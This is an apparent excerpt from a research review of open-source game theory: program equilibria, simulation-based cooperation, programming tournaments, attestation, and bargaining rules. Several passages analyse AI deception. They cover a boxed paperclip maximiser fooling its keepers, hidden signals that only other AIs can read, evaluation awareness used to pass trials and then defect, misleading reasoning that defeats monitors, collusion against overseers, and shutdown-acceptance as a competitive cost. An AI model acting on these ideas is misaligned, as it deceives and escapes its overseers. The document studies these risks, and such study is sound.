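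## Can agents cooperate by simulating each other instead?

The simplest way to find out what a program will do is to run it. Row could submit a program that runs Column's program, with Row's own program as the input, and copies its move. Oesterheld told Filan that this would work if Column wrote its program after seeing Row's. Column would get 2 by submitting a program that cooperates and 0 by submitting one that defects. But if both players submit a copying program, the two programs run each other forever, which was the problem with Howard's first idea.

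### A small chance of cooperating outright

In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld ends the loop by adding a little randomness. His *ε-grounded FairBot* works like this:

1. With a small probability ε, it cooperates without running anything.
2. Otherwise, it runs the opponent's program against itself and copies the move.

Suppose both players submit it with ε = 0.1. Row's program will probably run Column's, which will probably run Row's again, and so on. But each program in the chain has a one-in-ten chance of cooperating outright, so eventually one does. The program that ran it copies that move, and so does every program further up the chain. Both players therefore cooperate every time. The average chain has 1/ε programs, or ten here, and only about one chain in 200 has more than 50.

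A program that always defects still gains against an ε-grounded FairBot, which cooperates with it with probability ε. The defector gets 3ε points on average and the FairBot gets −ε. Two ε-grounded FairBots get 2 points each, so a player gains by switching to defection only if 3ε is more than 2. Cooperation is therefore stable for any ε up to 2/3.

Defecting some of the time doesn't pay either. If Row switches to a program that cooperates with probability c, Column's program cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)c, and Row expects

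3[ε + (1 − ε)c] − c = 3ε + (2 − 3ε)c.

When ε is below 2/3, this increases with c, so Row does best to cooperate every time.

In practice, ε should be far smaller than 2/3, because the program loses ε points on average to every defector it plays. But a smaller ε makes the chain of simulations longer. At ε = 0.01, the average loss is only 0.01 points, but the average chain has 100 programs. Unlike the original, proof-searching FairBot, the ε-grounded version occasionally gets −1, so it isn't strictly unexploitable. Both versions cooperate with CooperateBot, passing up the extra point they could get by defecting.

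### A repeated game inside the programs

Oesterheld compares the ε-grounded FairBot to tit for tat, a strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. The innermost program in the chain plays the first round, and each program further out copies the move from the round before. The chance of another link, 1 − ε, corresponds to γ, the chance of another round. Cooperation requires 1 − ε to be at least 1/3, the same threshold as for γ in the repeated game.

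Only the two outermost moves earn points, so the game is still one-shot. Row wants its program to cooperate in the simulation and defect in the real game, but the program gets the same input in both, so it can't distinguish them.

Oesterheld's method also turns other strategies for repeated two-player games into programs for a single play, provided the strategy uses only the opponent's last move. With more than two players, however, the programs may never finish. Suppose each of three programs runs both of the others with probability 1 − ε. At ε = 0.1, each program starts 1.8 new ones on average, so the number of programs tends to grow. By the reasoning of Cooper and colleagues, such a program has at most a one in nine chance of ever finishing.

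A program could run just one opponent's program, chosen at random. That is enough in a three-player prisoner's dilemma, where defecting punishes everybody. It doesn't work when a punishment has to target a specific player, because if player 1 runs player 2's program and it defects, player 1 can't tell whether player 2 is cheating or punishing player 3 for cheating.

Cooper and colleagues solve this by having each program calculate at the start how many rounds to simulate. The program reads a list of random numbers between 0 and 1 and counts how many come before the first one below ε. If the count is zero, it makes its opening move. Otherwise, it simulates each earlier round by running all the programs, including itself, on the same list with some of the first numbers removed, which lowers their counts. This gives it a full record of the earlier rounds, so it can punish whoever defected first.

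These programs finish with probability 1, but for small ε their average running time is infinite because they repeat the same simulations. If they store and reuse the results, the average becomes finite and grows only as a polynomial in 1/ε.

### What shared randomness adds

If all the programs read the same list of random numbers, they are always on the same round. Cooper and colleagues proved that they can then sustain any feasible payoffs that give every player more than its threat point, including payoffs that require a shared coin toss.

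If each program has its own list, simulation can't achieve every outcome that Tennenholtz's theorem allows. Cooper and colleagues show this with an example of three pirates who have 30 gold pieces. If all three cooperate, each gets 10. If pirate 1 defects, he gets 14, and any pirate who cooperated gets nothing. He still gets 14 if pirates 2 and 3 defect too. They can reduce his share only if each hires a lawyer, in which case all three pirates get 9.

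Suppose that pirate 1 submits a program that defects three times in four. The other two pirates each run it with their own random numbers, so each has at most a 3/4 chance of seeing it defect. What each sees is independent of what the other sees and of what pirate 1 actually does. They therefore both hire a lawyer at most 9/16 of the time, and pirate 1 averages at least 10.75 gold pieces despite this punishment, more than the 10 he would get by cooperating. With a shared list of random numbers, both would see the defection exactly when it happened. Tennenholtz's programs also avoid this problem, because they compare texts and can detect any change. Cooper and colleagues proved that, without shared randomness, programs that learn about each other only by simulation can't sustain full cooperation among these pirates.

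The prisoner's dilemma used here is easier, because cooperating always lowers a player's own score by 1 point and raises the other's by 3. In games where the effects of the players' moves add up like this, separate random numbers are enough to sustain all the payoffs in Tennenholtz's theorem that give each player more than its threat point.

In other two-player games, a single simulation may not be enough. In one of Cooper and colleagues' examples, player 1 has $3 and can keep it or send it to player 2. Money sent doubles to $6, and player 2 either returns $4 or keeps it all. Suppose player 1 simulates player 2's program once and sends the money if the program returns the $4. A program that keeps everything a quarter of the time passes this check three times in four, and earns $3 on average when it passes. Its overall average is $2.25, more than the $2 it would get by always returning the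 $4. If player 1 instead runs two simulations with fresh random numbers, and sends the money only if the program returns the $4 both times, that average falls to about $1.69, and cheating no longer earns more than always returning the $4.

### Can a simulator cooperate with a prover?

Two groups that build agents independently might choose different methods, with one agent simulating its partners and the other looking for proofs about them. Oesterheld (2022) proved in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* that such agents can still cooperate.

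Suppose Row submits an ε-grounded FairBot and Column submits the original FairBot. If Column's program cooperates, Row's certainly will, because it either cooperates outright or copies Column's move. Column's program cooperates if it finds a proof that Row's will, so if such a proof exists, Row's program does cooperate. By Löb's theorem, the proof exists, and both programs cooperate.

The argument is even simpler for a program that cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent will too". That statement follows directly from the ε-grounded FairBot's code, so Löb's theorem isn't needed.

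PrudentBot requires a proof that its opponent defects against DefectBot, but the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε. Oesterheld therefore relaxes the test so that the opponent only has to defect against DefectBot with probability at least θ. If θ is no more than 1 − ε, the two programs cooperate. If θ is higher, PrudentBot defects and gets 3ε points on average. CliqueBot and all of these programs still defect against each other, except that the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with probability ε.

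This helps the handshake argument, because agents don't have to agree on a program, or even on a way of checking each other, before they meet. But Oesterheld mostly sets aside limits on time and proof length. *A failed solution to open-source game theory*, an online post, describes a program called BudgetBot that copies its opponent's simulated move but defects if the simulation takes more than a second. BudgetBot can cooperate with an ε-grounded FairBot, but it defects if the chain of simulations takes too long. An ε-grounded FairBot that simulates a proof-searching opponent also has to run the whole search.

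### The tournaments of 2013 and 2014

Programmers tried both simulation and code analysis in a tournament on the forum LessWrong, years before Oesterheld's paper. Mennen (2013), in *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results*, reported on 21 programs that each played one round against every other. Each program received its opponent's source code and had ten seconds to choose. A program that crashed or ran out of time scored as if it had cooperated, while its opponent scored as if the failed program had defected.

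*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* describes the result as a complete failure of code analysis, in which the top three finishers ignored their opponents' code and played at random. Mennen's post confirms that the top three did this. Margaret Sy's winning program defected about 80% of the time, and the next two chose each move half the time.

But the ranking depended a lot on luck. Three programs that always cooperated scored 24, 26 and 28 points. When a commenter reran the tournament 100 times, Sy's program came third on average, and the other two random programs came sixth and seventh. The top two programs in the rerun, by Quinn and selbram, did examine their opponents, but they hardly ever cooperated. In the original tournament, Quinn's program cooperated only with the three that always cooperated, and selbram's defected against everyone.

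Oesterheld recalls a winner that contained the words other programs searched for, and then defected. That description fits selbram's program better than Sy's. One opponent cooperated with selbram's program because it found the word "quine" in that program's code.

Selbram had hoped for more cooperation. Selbram's program was a variant of MimicBot, a program entrants already knew, which occasionally cooperates outright and otherwise copies its simulated opponent's move. MimicBot is essentially an ε-grounded FairBot. Selbram added a check meant to catch opponents that didn't simulate properly, and expected to meet many more MimicBots. Instead, four of the 21 programs played at random, and a single simulation of a random player is little help in predicting its next move. Another entrant's program crashed whenever it simulated an opponent that ran code of its own. Quinn's program waited nine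 seconds before defecting, so that any opponent that ran it twice would run out of time and lose a point.

Quinn gained nothing from that lost point except a better place in the ranking. A prize for the highest score gives entrants a reason to lower each other's scores that isn't in the prisoner's dilemma itself. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives* addresses this problem. So the 2013 tournament mostly showed how hard it is to write such programs in a hurry, and it provides little evidence about whether capable agents could use them.

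The 2014 tournament made simulation much easier. Its eleven programs couldn't read each other's code, but they could run each other in a sealed-off sandbox, with a time limit and a made-up history of earlier moves. Each match lasted 100 rounds. The lower-scoring half dropped out after each stage, and the organiser ran the whole tournament 1,000 times. In 963 runs, the same three programs reached the final and cooperated with each other throughout. All three simulated their opponent to check whether it would punish a defection, and cooperated if it would.

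Repetition could explain much of this cooperation, although both sides knew which round was the last. In standard theory, that knowledge leads players to defect in the last round and therefore in every earlier one. The programs could avoid this by simulating an opponent's final rounds in advance and punishing a defection before it happened.

### Running code or reasoning about it

| | FairBot | ε-grounded FairBot |
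|---|---|---|
| What it needs | Code that it can prove things about | A copy of the opponent that it can run, and random numbers |
| Cost | A search that may be impossibly long | About 1/ε program runs against its own kind |
| Average score against DefectBot | 0 | −ε |
| Against a reworded copy of itself | Cooperates | Cooperates |

Simulation looks like the more practical method for AI systems built on large neural networks. As Cooper and colleagues point out, it works even when the opponent's program is hard to interpret, because the agent needs only a copy of the program and enough computing power to run it. An agent could simulate a partner far more intelligent than itself without understanding how that partner works, which weakens the link between intelligence and cooperation.

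The simulation has to match the real game. *A failed solution to open-source game theory* considers a program that tests whether its opponent would cooperate with CooperateBot. An opponent can recognise CooperateBot, cooperate in the test and defect in the real game. The ε-grounded FairBot avoids this by running its opponent against the same program the opponent will face in the real game. But a real AI agent might notice other differences, such as a clock that runs too fast. Quinn's 2013 program used a similar check. It tested whether its nine-second wait had really taken place, in case an opponent had removed the wait before simulating it, but no opponent had done so.

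## What if agents see each other only partly or can be deceived?

An agent can get 3 points instead of 2 by faking a logical handshake and then defecting. FairBot and similar programs avoid this problem because each receives the code its opponent actually runs. Real agents may see much less of each other, and each may control what the other sees.

Nate Soares, who developed functional decision theory with Yudkowsky, accepts that ideal agents would cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. He grants that an agent that would keep a deal has a strong incentive to make its mind easy to read, so its partner can see that it would. But he thinks the incentive to seem easy to read while planning to cheat is even stronger.

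In his example, a paperclip maximiser is locked in a box, and its keepers might release it in return for half the universe. They study its code, don't fully understand it, and guess that there's a 50% chance it will keep the deal. They prefer an average of a quarter of the universe to nothing, so they let it out. But they would have made the same guess about a traitor that looked the same to them, and the traitor would end up with the whole universe instead of half. So even if the guess was reasonable, it gave the AI no reason to keep its word.

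The AI could also be readable to some partners and not to others. Soares imagines that it hides a password in a part of its mind that its keepers can't decipher, and cooperates only with agents that can find the password. A more capable AI finds it, and the two cooperate. The keepers can't, so the AI defects against them even though they understand almost everything else about it.

### When is it worth trusting a partner?

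A toy model from an online post shows how an agent might act when it isn't sure what it has met. UncertainBot faces PrudentBot with probability q and CooperateBot otherwise. PrudentBot can tell what UncertainBot will do and won't cooperate with a defector. If UncertainBot cooperates, it gets 2 from either opponent. If it defects, it gets 0 from PrudentBot and 3 from CooperateBot, or 3(1 − q) on average. Defecting is better when

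3(1 − q) > 2, or q < 1/3.

Now suppose the opponent is PrudentBot with probability q and DefectBot otherwise. UncertainBot's expected payoff is 2q − (1 − q) = 3q − 1 if it cooperates and 0 if it defects, so it should cooperate if q is above 1/3.

TraitorBot takes advantage of this. It knows what UncertainBot believes and defects when UncertainBot will trust it. If UncertainBot thinks there is an even chance that its opponent is PrudentBot, it cooperates, and TraitorBot gets 3. UncertainBot can protect itself by being more suspicious, but then it also misses out on cooperating with real PrudentBots. It also can't allow for TraitorBot if it has never thought of such an agent.

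TraitorBot never has a reason to cooperate with this UncertainBot, because UncertainBot's move depends only on its belief, and TraitorBot's choice doesn't affect that belief. An inspection could change this. Suppose UncertainBot inspects its opponent first, and defects if the inspection raises an alarm. The alarm goes off with probability d if the opponent is going to defect, and with probability f if it is going to cooperate. TraitorBot then expects 3(1 − d) from defecting. From cooperating it expects 2(1 − f) − f, which is 2 − 3f. It does better to cooperate if

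d − f > 1/3.

Agents that reason alike faced the same threshold of a third. An inspection that catches half of all defectors and wrongly accuses one cooperator in ten would meet it.

That requirement seems low, but it depends on the payoffs. Two AIs that would lose very little by fighting need to be almost certain of each other before they agree to a split. It's also unclear whether greater intelligence helps, since it might make UncertainBot better at inspecting and TraitorBot better at hiding. Some people in online debates expect AIs to trust each other more easily than humans do because they can show each other their code. Another participant replied that any code can be faked, so two sufficiently advanced agents will always be suspicious of each other. Neither side has shown whether inspecting or hiding improves faster as agents become more capable.

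Outside a game, moves also aren't labeled as cooperation or defection. An agent deciding whether to build a machine designed by a superintelligence can see the whole design and still not know whether the superintelligence has cooperated.

### Deviations that nobody can detect

Duclaux and colleagues also proved a general result about agents that can hide what they will do. In their model of partial transparency, a program receives a list of programs that its opponent might be, with a probability for each, instead of the opponent's code. The list depends on the opponent's real program, but different programs can produce the same list. The model reduces to the ordinary program game if every list names the right program with certainty, and to the original prisoner's dilemma if every opponent produces the same list, because the players then learn nothing about each other.

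A player has *undetectable deviations* if it can always change what its program does without changing what the other player observes. More exactly, for any program the player might submit, any list that program might receive, and any move, there must be another program that looks the same to the other player and makes that move when it receives that list.

The theorem says that if both players have undetectable deviations, the outcomes of the pure program equilibria are exactly the pure Nash equilibria of the original game. ("Pure" means that the players don't choose their programs at random.) In the prisoner's dilemma, only mutual defection is left. The argument is short:

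1. Suppose that two programs are in equilibrium and both cooperate.
2. Row replaces its program with one that looks the same to Column but defects.
3. Column's program receives the same list as before, so it still cooperates.
4. Row now gets 3 instead of 2, so the original pair wasn't in equilibrium after all.

Information about Row supports cooperation only if Column would have seen something different had Row been going to defect. This is true however clever the programs are and however much they reveal, even if Row discloses who built it, how large it is and everything it has ever done.

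In the prisoner's dilemma, one player with undetectable deviations is enough to rule out cooperation. Duclaux and colleagues prove that, in a pure equilibrium, such a player always makes the best response to the other player's move. If Row is that player, it defects. Column can get at least 0 by submitting DefectBot, so it won't accept the −1 it would get by cooperating, and both players defect. An agent therefore can't secure cooperation just by making itself perfectly readable, because it also has to be able to read its partner.

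However, the condition is demanding because it has to hold for every program the player might submit. If even one cooperative program is impossible to imitate, the theorem no longer applies. Every group of programs that look alike must also contain at least one program for each move. This is impossible if the system identifies each program exactly, because each group then contains only one program.

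### Tests that an agent can recognise

Duclaux and colleagues describe an agent that others can judge only by testing it. Suppose Column can't read the code of Row's agent but can put it through a hundred trial games. If the agent can recognise a trial, it can cooperate in all hundred and defect in the real game, and running more trials wouldn't help.

But a single trial would be enough if the agent couldn't tell it from the real game, just as an ε-grounded FairBot needs only one simulation. If Column copies the agent's move in the trial, the agent does best to cooperate every time.

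Most real cases probably lie in between. Suppose the agent works out which game it is in with probability r, and otherwise can't tell. It can defect when it knows the game is real and cooperate the rest of the time. It then passes every trial and averages 3r + 2(1 − r) = 2 + r in the real game, so even a slight ability to recognize that game raises its average payoff. Column averages 2(1 − r) − r = 2 − 3r. If r is above 2/3, Column would have done better to defect without running the trial.

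Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness when AI systems have it, and Duclaux and colleagues cite it as the same concern.

### How much transparency is enough?

Duclaux and colleagues also measured how cooperation changes as programs learn less about each other. They used the same eight programs as in their population simulations. Besides CooperateBot, DefectBot, DupocBot and CupodBot, these include four that simulate the opponent to see how it treats other programs:

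- TitForTatBot cooperates if the opponent would cooperate with CooperateBot.
- DBot defects if the opponent would cooperate with DefectBot, and otherwise cooperates.
- OBot cooperates if the opponent would cooperate with both CooperateBot and DefectBot.
- EBot defects if the opponent would cooperate with DefectBot. Otherwise, it cooperates if the opponent would cooperate with CooperateBot or with a program that mirrors its opponent.

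When every program can read its opponent in full, the equilibria fall into three groups:

| Probability that both cooperate | Programs that each player uses | Points for each player |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | DupocBot, alone or mixed with CooperateBot, TitForTatBot or both | 2 |
| 11/18 | CooperateBot half the time, OBot a third, EBot a sixth | 1.5 |
| 0 | DefectBot, alone or mixed with OBot | 0 |

In every fully cooperative equilibrium, both players use DupocBot at least a ninth of the time, and CooperateBot makes up at most two-thirds of the mixture. DefectBot gets 3 points from CooperateBot and nothing from the other two. If CooperateBot's share were above two-thirds, DefectBot would average more than the 2 points players get from mutual cooperation, so a player would gain by switching to it.

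The simulated populations all reached the first group, but not always with the same survivors. CooperateBot, DupocBot and TitForTatBot all survived in 955 of the 1,000 runs, while in eight runs DupocBot was the only survivor.

The researchers then gave each program only partial information about its opponent, in the form of a list that assigned the highest probabilities to the opponent's real program and others close to it. They measured closeness either by how often two programs make different moves against the same opponents or by how many edits turn one program's code into the other's. They defined transparency as the share of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the list removes. With eight equally likely programs, identifying the opponent takes three yes-or-no answers, so a transparency of 1/3 is worth about one answer.

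Each program also had a caution threshold. It cooperated only if the list gave at least that much probability to opponents with which it would cooperate if it were sure who they were. The table gives the lowest transparency at which full cooperation became an equilibrium:

| Caution threshold | Programs blurred by behaviour | Programs blurred by code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
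| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The shift from defection to cooperation is sudden. With a caution threshold of 0.8 and programs blurred by behaviour, every equilibrium leads to mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48, full cooperation is an equilibrium, and every simulated population reached it. At lower transparencies, populations ended in mutual defection, except in three narrow ranges where they kept cycling between programs and both players cooperated about a fifth of the time.

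More cautious programs need more transparency to cooperate, and programs that require certainty never reach full cooperation unless they can identify each other exactly. An agent could therefore be too wary of being cheated to cooperate with anyone it only partly understands.

The exact figures probably don't generalize much beyond this set of eight programs. They also depend on an assumption about how long a proof must be to show that another search failed, which is an unsettled question. Under the opposite assumption, full cooperation still appears at high transparency, but there isn't always a single critical level.

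A bigger limitation is that the experiments tested how much vagueness cooperation can withstand, but didn't test deception. The list always gave the most weight to the real program and its neighbours, and no player could write a new program that looked like DupocBot but defected. Duclaux and colleagues mainly wanted to prevent AI systems from colluding against their overseers, and they suggest controlling what the systems can learn about each other. Drexler's proposal relies partly on the same measure.

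### Building a successor together

If two AIs can't verify each other, they might still be able to build the kind of jointly trusted system that Yudkowsky mentioned to D'Angelo. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, a message to a mailing list about advanced AI, compared the AIs to two companies that want to work together. If the companies trade, they have to bargain, enforce contracts and worry about what the other isn't telling them. Merging avoids some of these problems but leaves them with employees whose interests differ from the company's.

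Two AIs could merge by building a new AI that maximises a weighted average of their goals and then giving it all their information and assets. Each would need to check the new AI only while they were building it. Dai thought this would be much easier than proving what code an existing AI is running. That makes sense, because both sides can watch every part go into the new AI, while an existing one may have had years to hide something.

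The handover could itself be a prisoner's dilemma, because each AI would like to receive the other's resources and keep its own. Someone in a later discussion suggested that the AIs could program their successor so that, if only one of them hands over its resources, the successor acts exactly as that AI would have acted alone. Neither AI would then be worse off for handing everything over.

People in these discussions acknowledged that they were assuming two AIs could securely build a successor together. The AIs would also need to communicate, work side by side and stay evenly matched until the successor was finished. By then, they would no longer be strangers making a single choice, and the successor would enforce their deal much as a court does.

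It's also unclear what they would average, because AI systems built from neural networks may not have explicit goals that can be copied and weighted. One reply was that they could still negotiate a successor whose values are a compromise between their own. But to agree on how much weight each side's values get, they would probably have to look inside each other's networks, which merging was supposed to make unnecessary.

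If the successor is a neural network, the two AIs may not learn much by watching its construction. They could check the training data and every line of the training code. Developers can already do this with their own models, but they can't guarantee that the models will always behave as intended, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute. More capable AIs might understand how to build a system with exactly the goals they want, but the argument for merging assumes that they do.

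*Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* argues that an AI that lets humans shut it down or alter its successors seemingly couldn't merge with one that doesn't. If merging is a large advantage, these safety features could put an AI at a disadvantage.

### Proving which model is running

Howard's players could be cheated by an opponent that displayed CliqueBot and ran something else. Modern hardware and cryptography can partly prevent this.

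The less demanding method uses a *trusted execution environment*, a protected area of a computer chip in which code runs without outside interference. Phones use one to check a user's fingerprint. The chip can perform *remote attestation*, which *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) describes as proving to someone who can't inspect the machine that a program is running as expected. Researchers have begun to build this into groups of AI agents. The survey *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026) describes Omega, a system in which each agent's messages include a cryptographic fingerprint of its whole software configuration, which other agents can check before they agree to work with it.

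Two AI agents could use attestation to play CliqueBot without understanding each other. Each agent's protected area would run a short program that cooperates if the two agents' fingerprints match and defects otherwise. The fingerprint would have to cover the model's weights (the numbers that determine how a network behaves), its prompt and the short program. The program would also need to control the agent's move. This seems to be the most practical form of the handshake at present, but it doesn't depend on intelligence, since even very simple devices with the right chips could do it.

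This does depend on the chips being secure. Security researchers have extracted the secret keys that sign these attestations from up-to-date Intel machines by tapping the connection between processor and memory. With the stolen keys, they ran AI workloads outside the protected area and still passed the check. An attacker needs access to the machine to do this, but an agent trying to cheat may well run on hardware that it or its allies control.

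A *zero-knowledge proof* removes the need to trust a chip maker. The owner of a model first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that fixes the weights without revealing them. The owner can then attach a proof to any output, showing that the committed model produced it from a given input. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reviews these systems. Anyone can check a proof in milliseconds to seconds, but producing one takes a lot of computation. In one system, proving a single pass of about 2,000 tokens (word fragments) through a model with 13 billion weights takes almost 15 minutes. The review also lists a company's report of a system that proves 53 tokens a second for a model more than twice that size. The two figures aren't directly comparable, but proofs for mid-sized models may be becoming practical.

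*Sable* (2026) describes a system that proves a language model's output exactly, but each proof reveals a little about the model's weights. After about 19,000 proofs, a client could recover all the weights. The system therefore suits models whose weights are already public. An agent could run such a model itself, so it needs the proof only to confirm that its partner is using that model.

Proofs of training could help with the successor by letting each AI confirm that the other had followed the agreed procedure. For models with 3 to 13 billion weights, proving one step of an efficient kind of fine-tuning takes two to four minutes, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. At that rate, proving a one-day run on the same hardware would take almost three years.

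For a handshake, Row needs to know that Column would have defected if Row had been going to defect, and neither technology directly establishes this. It is a fact about how Column's model responds to many inputs, while a proof that the model outputs "cooperate" on one input shows only what Column will do. Attestation establishes only which code is running, so TraitorBot could pass the check with its own true fingerprint. *AI Identity* (2026) notes that a trusted execution environment "will faithfully execute whatever code it is given" and can't verify that an agent's intent is legitimate.

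### Reading a neural network

So an agent that knows which network its partner is running still has to work out what that network will do. It could ask. *Did you lie?* (2026), a study of lie detectors, put 22 yes-or-no questions to an ordinary version of Meta's Llama 3.3 model and to a version that researchers had trained to have a hidden objective. The ordinary model falsely confessed on four of them, saying among other things that it had a hidden objective and that its training had taught it to conceal its motives. A partner that defected after any such confession would defect against a model that had nothing to hide. In the inspection model, f would then be 1, and even catching every traitor could not make up for that.

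A partner could also read the reasoning a model writes before it acts. Developers already use one AI agent to monitor another by reviewing its actions and reasoning. But in December 2026, AISI reported that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, based on its pre-release tests of models. A model that can write misleading reasoning can also deviate without being detected by a partner that reads only this reasoning.

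The remaining option is to examine the network's internal calculations. Duclaux and colleagues expect this to help agents identify features of each other's processing and respond to them, but they say the gap between their small programs and large neural networks still has to be closed. At present, one party can verify which network another is running far better than it can verify what that network will do. An advocate of the handshake can plausibly reply that superintelligences would be much better at reading networks than people are, but the networks would belong to other superintelligences, which might not want to be read.

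Two agents that could read each other's decision procedures perfectly might still lack important information. DiGiovanni and Clifton point out in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* that research on transparent agents had mostly neglected private information. For example, an agent might know its own army's strength while its rival can only guess. Both would prefer a settlement to a war, but each has a reason to exaggerate its strength, and a rival that doubts the claim may refuse terms it would have accepted if it had known the truth. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore study agents that can commit to disclosing their private information under certain conditions.

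## Which of the efficient outcomes would the agents settle on?

Two agents that can read each other perfectly and have nothing to hide still have to choose a deal. If they can randomise, they have more than the prisoner's dilemma's four outcomes to choose from, even though mutual cooperation seems the obvious choice. Suppose Column always cooperates, while Row cooperates 80% of the time and exploits Column the other 20%. Row expects 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 3 = 2.2 points, and Column expects 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.4.

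Both agents prefer this lottery to mutual defection. It is also Pareto-efficient, because any change that gives Column more leaves Row with less. More generally, if Row exploits Column with probability t and they otherwise both cooperate, Row gets 2 + t and Column gets 2 − 3t. Column prefers this to mutual defection if t is below 2/3. By Tennenholtz's folk theorem, programs that read each other's source code can sustain any of these lotteries in equilibrium.

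Two agents in exactly this game would probably still settle on mutual cooperation. It has the highest total payoff and treats the players alike, and Column loses three points for each point Row gains by moving away from it. But the deals that real AI systems might make are unlikely to be so symmetrical, which makes it much less clear what the agents should aim for.

### From a dilemma to a bargaining problem

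In other games, a program like FairBot can offer a deal in which it does its part if it can prove that the other program will too, and otherwise plays the Nash equilibrium. If two such programs offer different deals, neither finds its proof, and both end up at the equilibrium that the deals were meant to improve on. A program could offer several deals in turn, but its opponent would then accept only the one that gave it the highest payoff.

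Barasz and colleagues listed this as an open problem. They noted that their programs turn any finite game into a coordination or bargaining problem but don't show how to resolve it. They expected probabilistic reasoning to complicate the problem further, since it lets the agents use lotteries.

Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, explain why asymmetry matters. In a symmetric game, every impartial way of ranking outcomes recommends the same thing, provided that the players can toss a shared coin. That is no longer true in this game:

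| | Column picks A | Column picks B |
|---|---|---|
| Row picks A | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Row picks B | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

(A, A) has the higher total payoff, 5 against 4, but (B, B) is better for the worse-off player. Tossing a coin between them gives Row 3 and Column 1.5 on average, which has the highest product of payoffs, 4.5 against 4 for either outcome alone. If Row tries to maximize the total and Column tries to maximize the worse-off player's payoff, Row picks A, Column picks B, and both get 0.

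Impartiality rules out some claims. For example, no impartial ranking puts (1, 11) above (15, 10), because swapping the payoffs in (1, 11) gives (11, 1), which is worse for both players than (15, 10). But several reasonable claims may remain.

Stastny and colleagues also trained learning agents on repeated games of this kind. Learning methods that usually produce cooperation failed when the agents had incompatible ideas of a good outcome. Agents that could switch between several such ideas cooperated significantly more. But an agent that will accept either (A, A) or (B, B) gives its partner a reason to insist on the one the partner prefers. Stastny and colleagues found that even the more flexible agents faced this trade-off between avoiding exploitation and cooperating reliably.

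### The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions

Economists have proposed many rules for choosing a deal. The best known is the *Nash solution*, which picks the deal with the highest product of the players' gains over what they would get without a deal. The *Kalai–Smorodinsky solution* starts from the most each player could gain from a deal that leaves the other no worse off than without one. It gives both players the same fraction of that maximum gain, and makes the fraction as large as possible.

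Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, compares the rules using the example of a negotiation between the European Union and a country that wants to join. They have to agree on the tariff t, between 0 and 1, that the country will charge on imports from the EU. In one version, the EU's payoff is 1 − t and the country's is √t. Both get 0 if the talks fail.

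- **Nash:** the product (1 − t)√t is highest when t = 1/3. The EU gets 0.67 and the country 0.58.
- **Kalai–Smorodinsky:** each side could get at most 1, so their payoffs must be equal. Solving 1 − t = √t gives t ≈ 0.38, and each side gets 0.62.

The EU prefers the Nash solution and the country prefers Kalai–Smorodinsky. If each insists on its favourite, they get nothing, even though their proposed tariffs are only five percentage points apart. Clifton warns of the same danger for agents that commit to a single split of a prize. The deal fails if they use different bargaining solutions, or even if they estimate each other's payoffs slightly differently.

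Better reasoning wouldn't necessarily tell the agents which rule to use. Both rules pick efficient deals, treat players in identical positions alike, and give the same deal if a player's payoffs are rescaled. Nash added a fourth condition, that removing deals the players wouldn't have chosen shouldn't change the result, and proved that only his rule meets all four.

Kalai and Smorodinsky rejected that fourth condition. Suppose Row and Column can get 75 points each, give one player 100 and the other nothing, or use any lottery between these deals. Both rules choose 75 each. Now a new deal becomes available that gives Row 100 and Column 70. The Nash solution switches to it, because 100 × 70 is more than 75 × 75. Column loses 5 points even though the players' options have only improved. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution instead chooses a lottery that gives each player about 77 points on average.

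Kalai and Smorodinsky replaced Nash's fourth condition with the requirement that adding options should never hurt a player if the other player's best possible payoff stays the same. Only their rule meets both this requirement and Nash's first three conditions. No rule can therefore satisfy all four of Nash's conditions and this one, so even very clever agents have to give up a condition that looks reasonable.

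Both rules also only work if the agents know each other's true payoffs. If the country could convince the EU that its own payoff was t instead of √t, the Nash solution would set the tariff at 1/2 instead of 1/3, and the country's true payoff would be 0.71 instead of 0.58. So the agents have to be able to verify each other's goals as well as how they make decisions.

### How to refuse an unfair demand

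Yudkowsky proposed a way for an agent to deal with a partner whose idea of fairness differs from its own. Suppose two agents, Row and Column, have 10 points to divide. Row demands 6, but Column thinks 5 each would be fair. Always accepting would reward Row for asking for more, so Column accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6. Row then averages slightly less than 5, so it would have done better to ask for 5.

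The general rule is easy to derive. Let f be what Row would gain from the deal Column considers fair, and d what Row would gain from the deal it demands. If Column accepts with probability a, Row expects a × d. The demand doesn't pay if a × d is less than f, so Column should accept with a probability just below f/d. These are the results for 10 points, ignoring the small extra reduction:

| Row demands | Column accepts with probability | Row's average | Column's average |
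|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 6 | 0.83 | 5 | 3.33 |
| 8 | 0.63 | 5 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 5 | 0 |

The rule also works in the prisoner's dilemma. If Row demands the lottery that gives it 2.2 points, and Column thinks mutual cooperation is fair, Column should accept with a probability just below 2/2.2, or about 91%, and otherwise defect so that both get 0.

Column could deter Row just as well by refusing every demand above 5. But Column would then get nothing from a partner that sincerely believed it deserved 6, whereas the probabilistic rule would get Column 3.33 on average.

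Once Row has demanded 6, Column would get 4 by accepting, so following the rule still loses it 0.67 on average. Following the rule makes sense only if Row could have predicted the refusal and asked for less. An updateless agent would follow it anyway, because it was the best policy before the agent heard the demand. But if Row can't predict Column's response, or demands 6 regardless, Column gains nothing by refusing.

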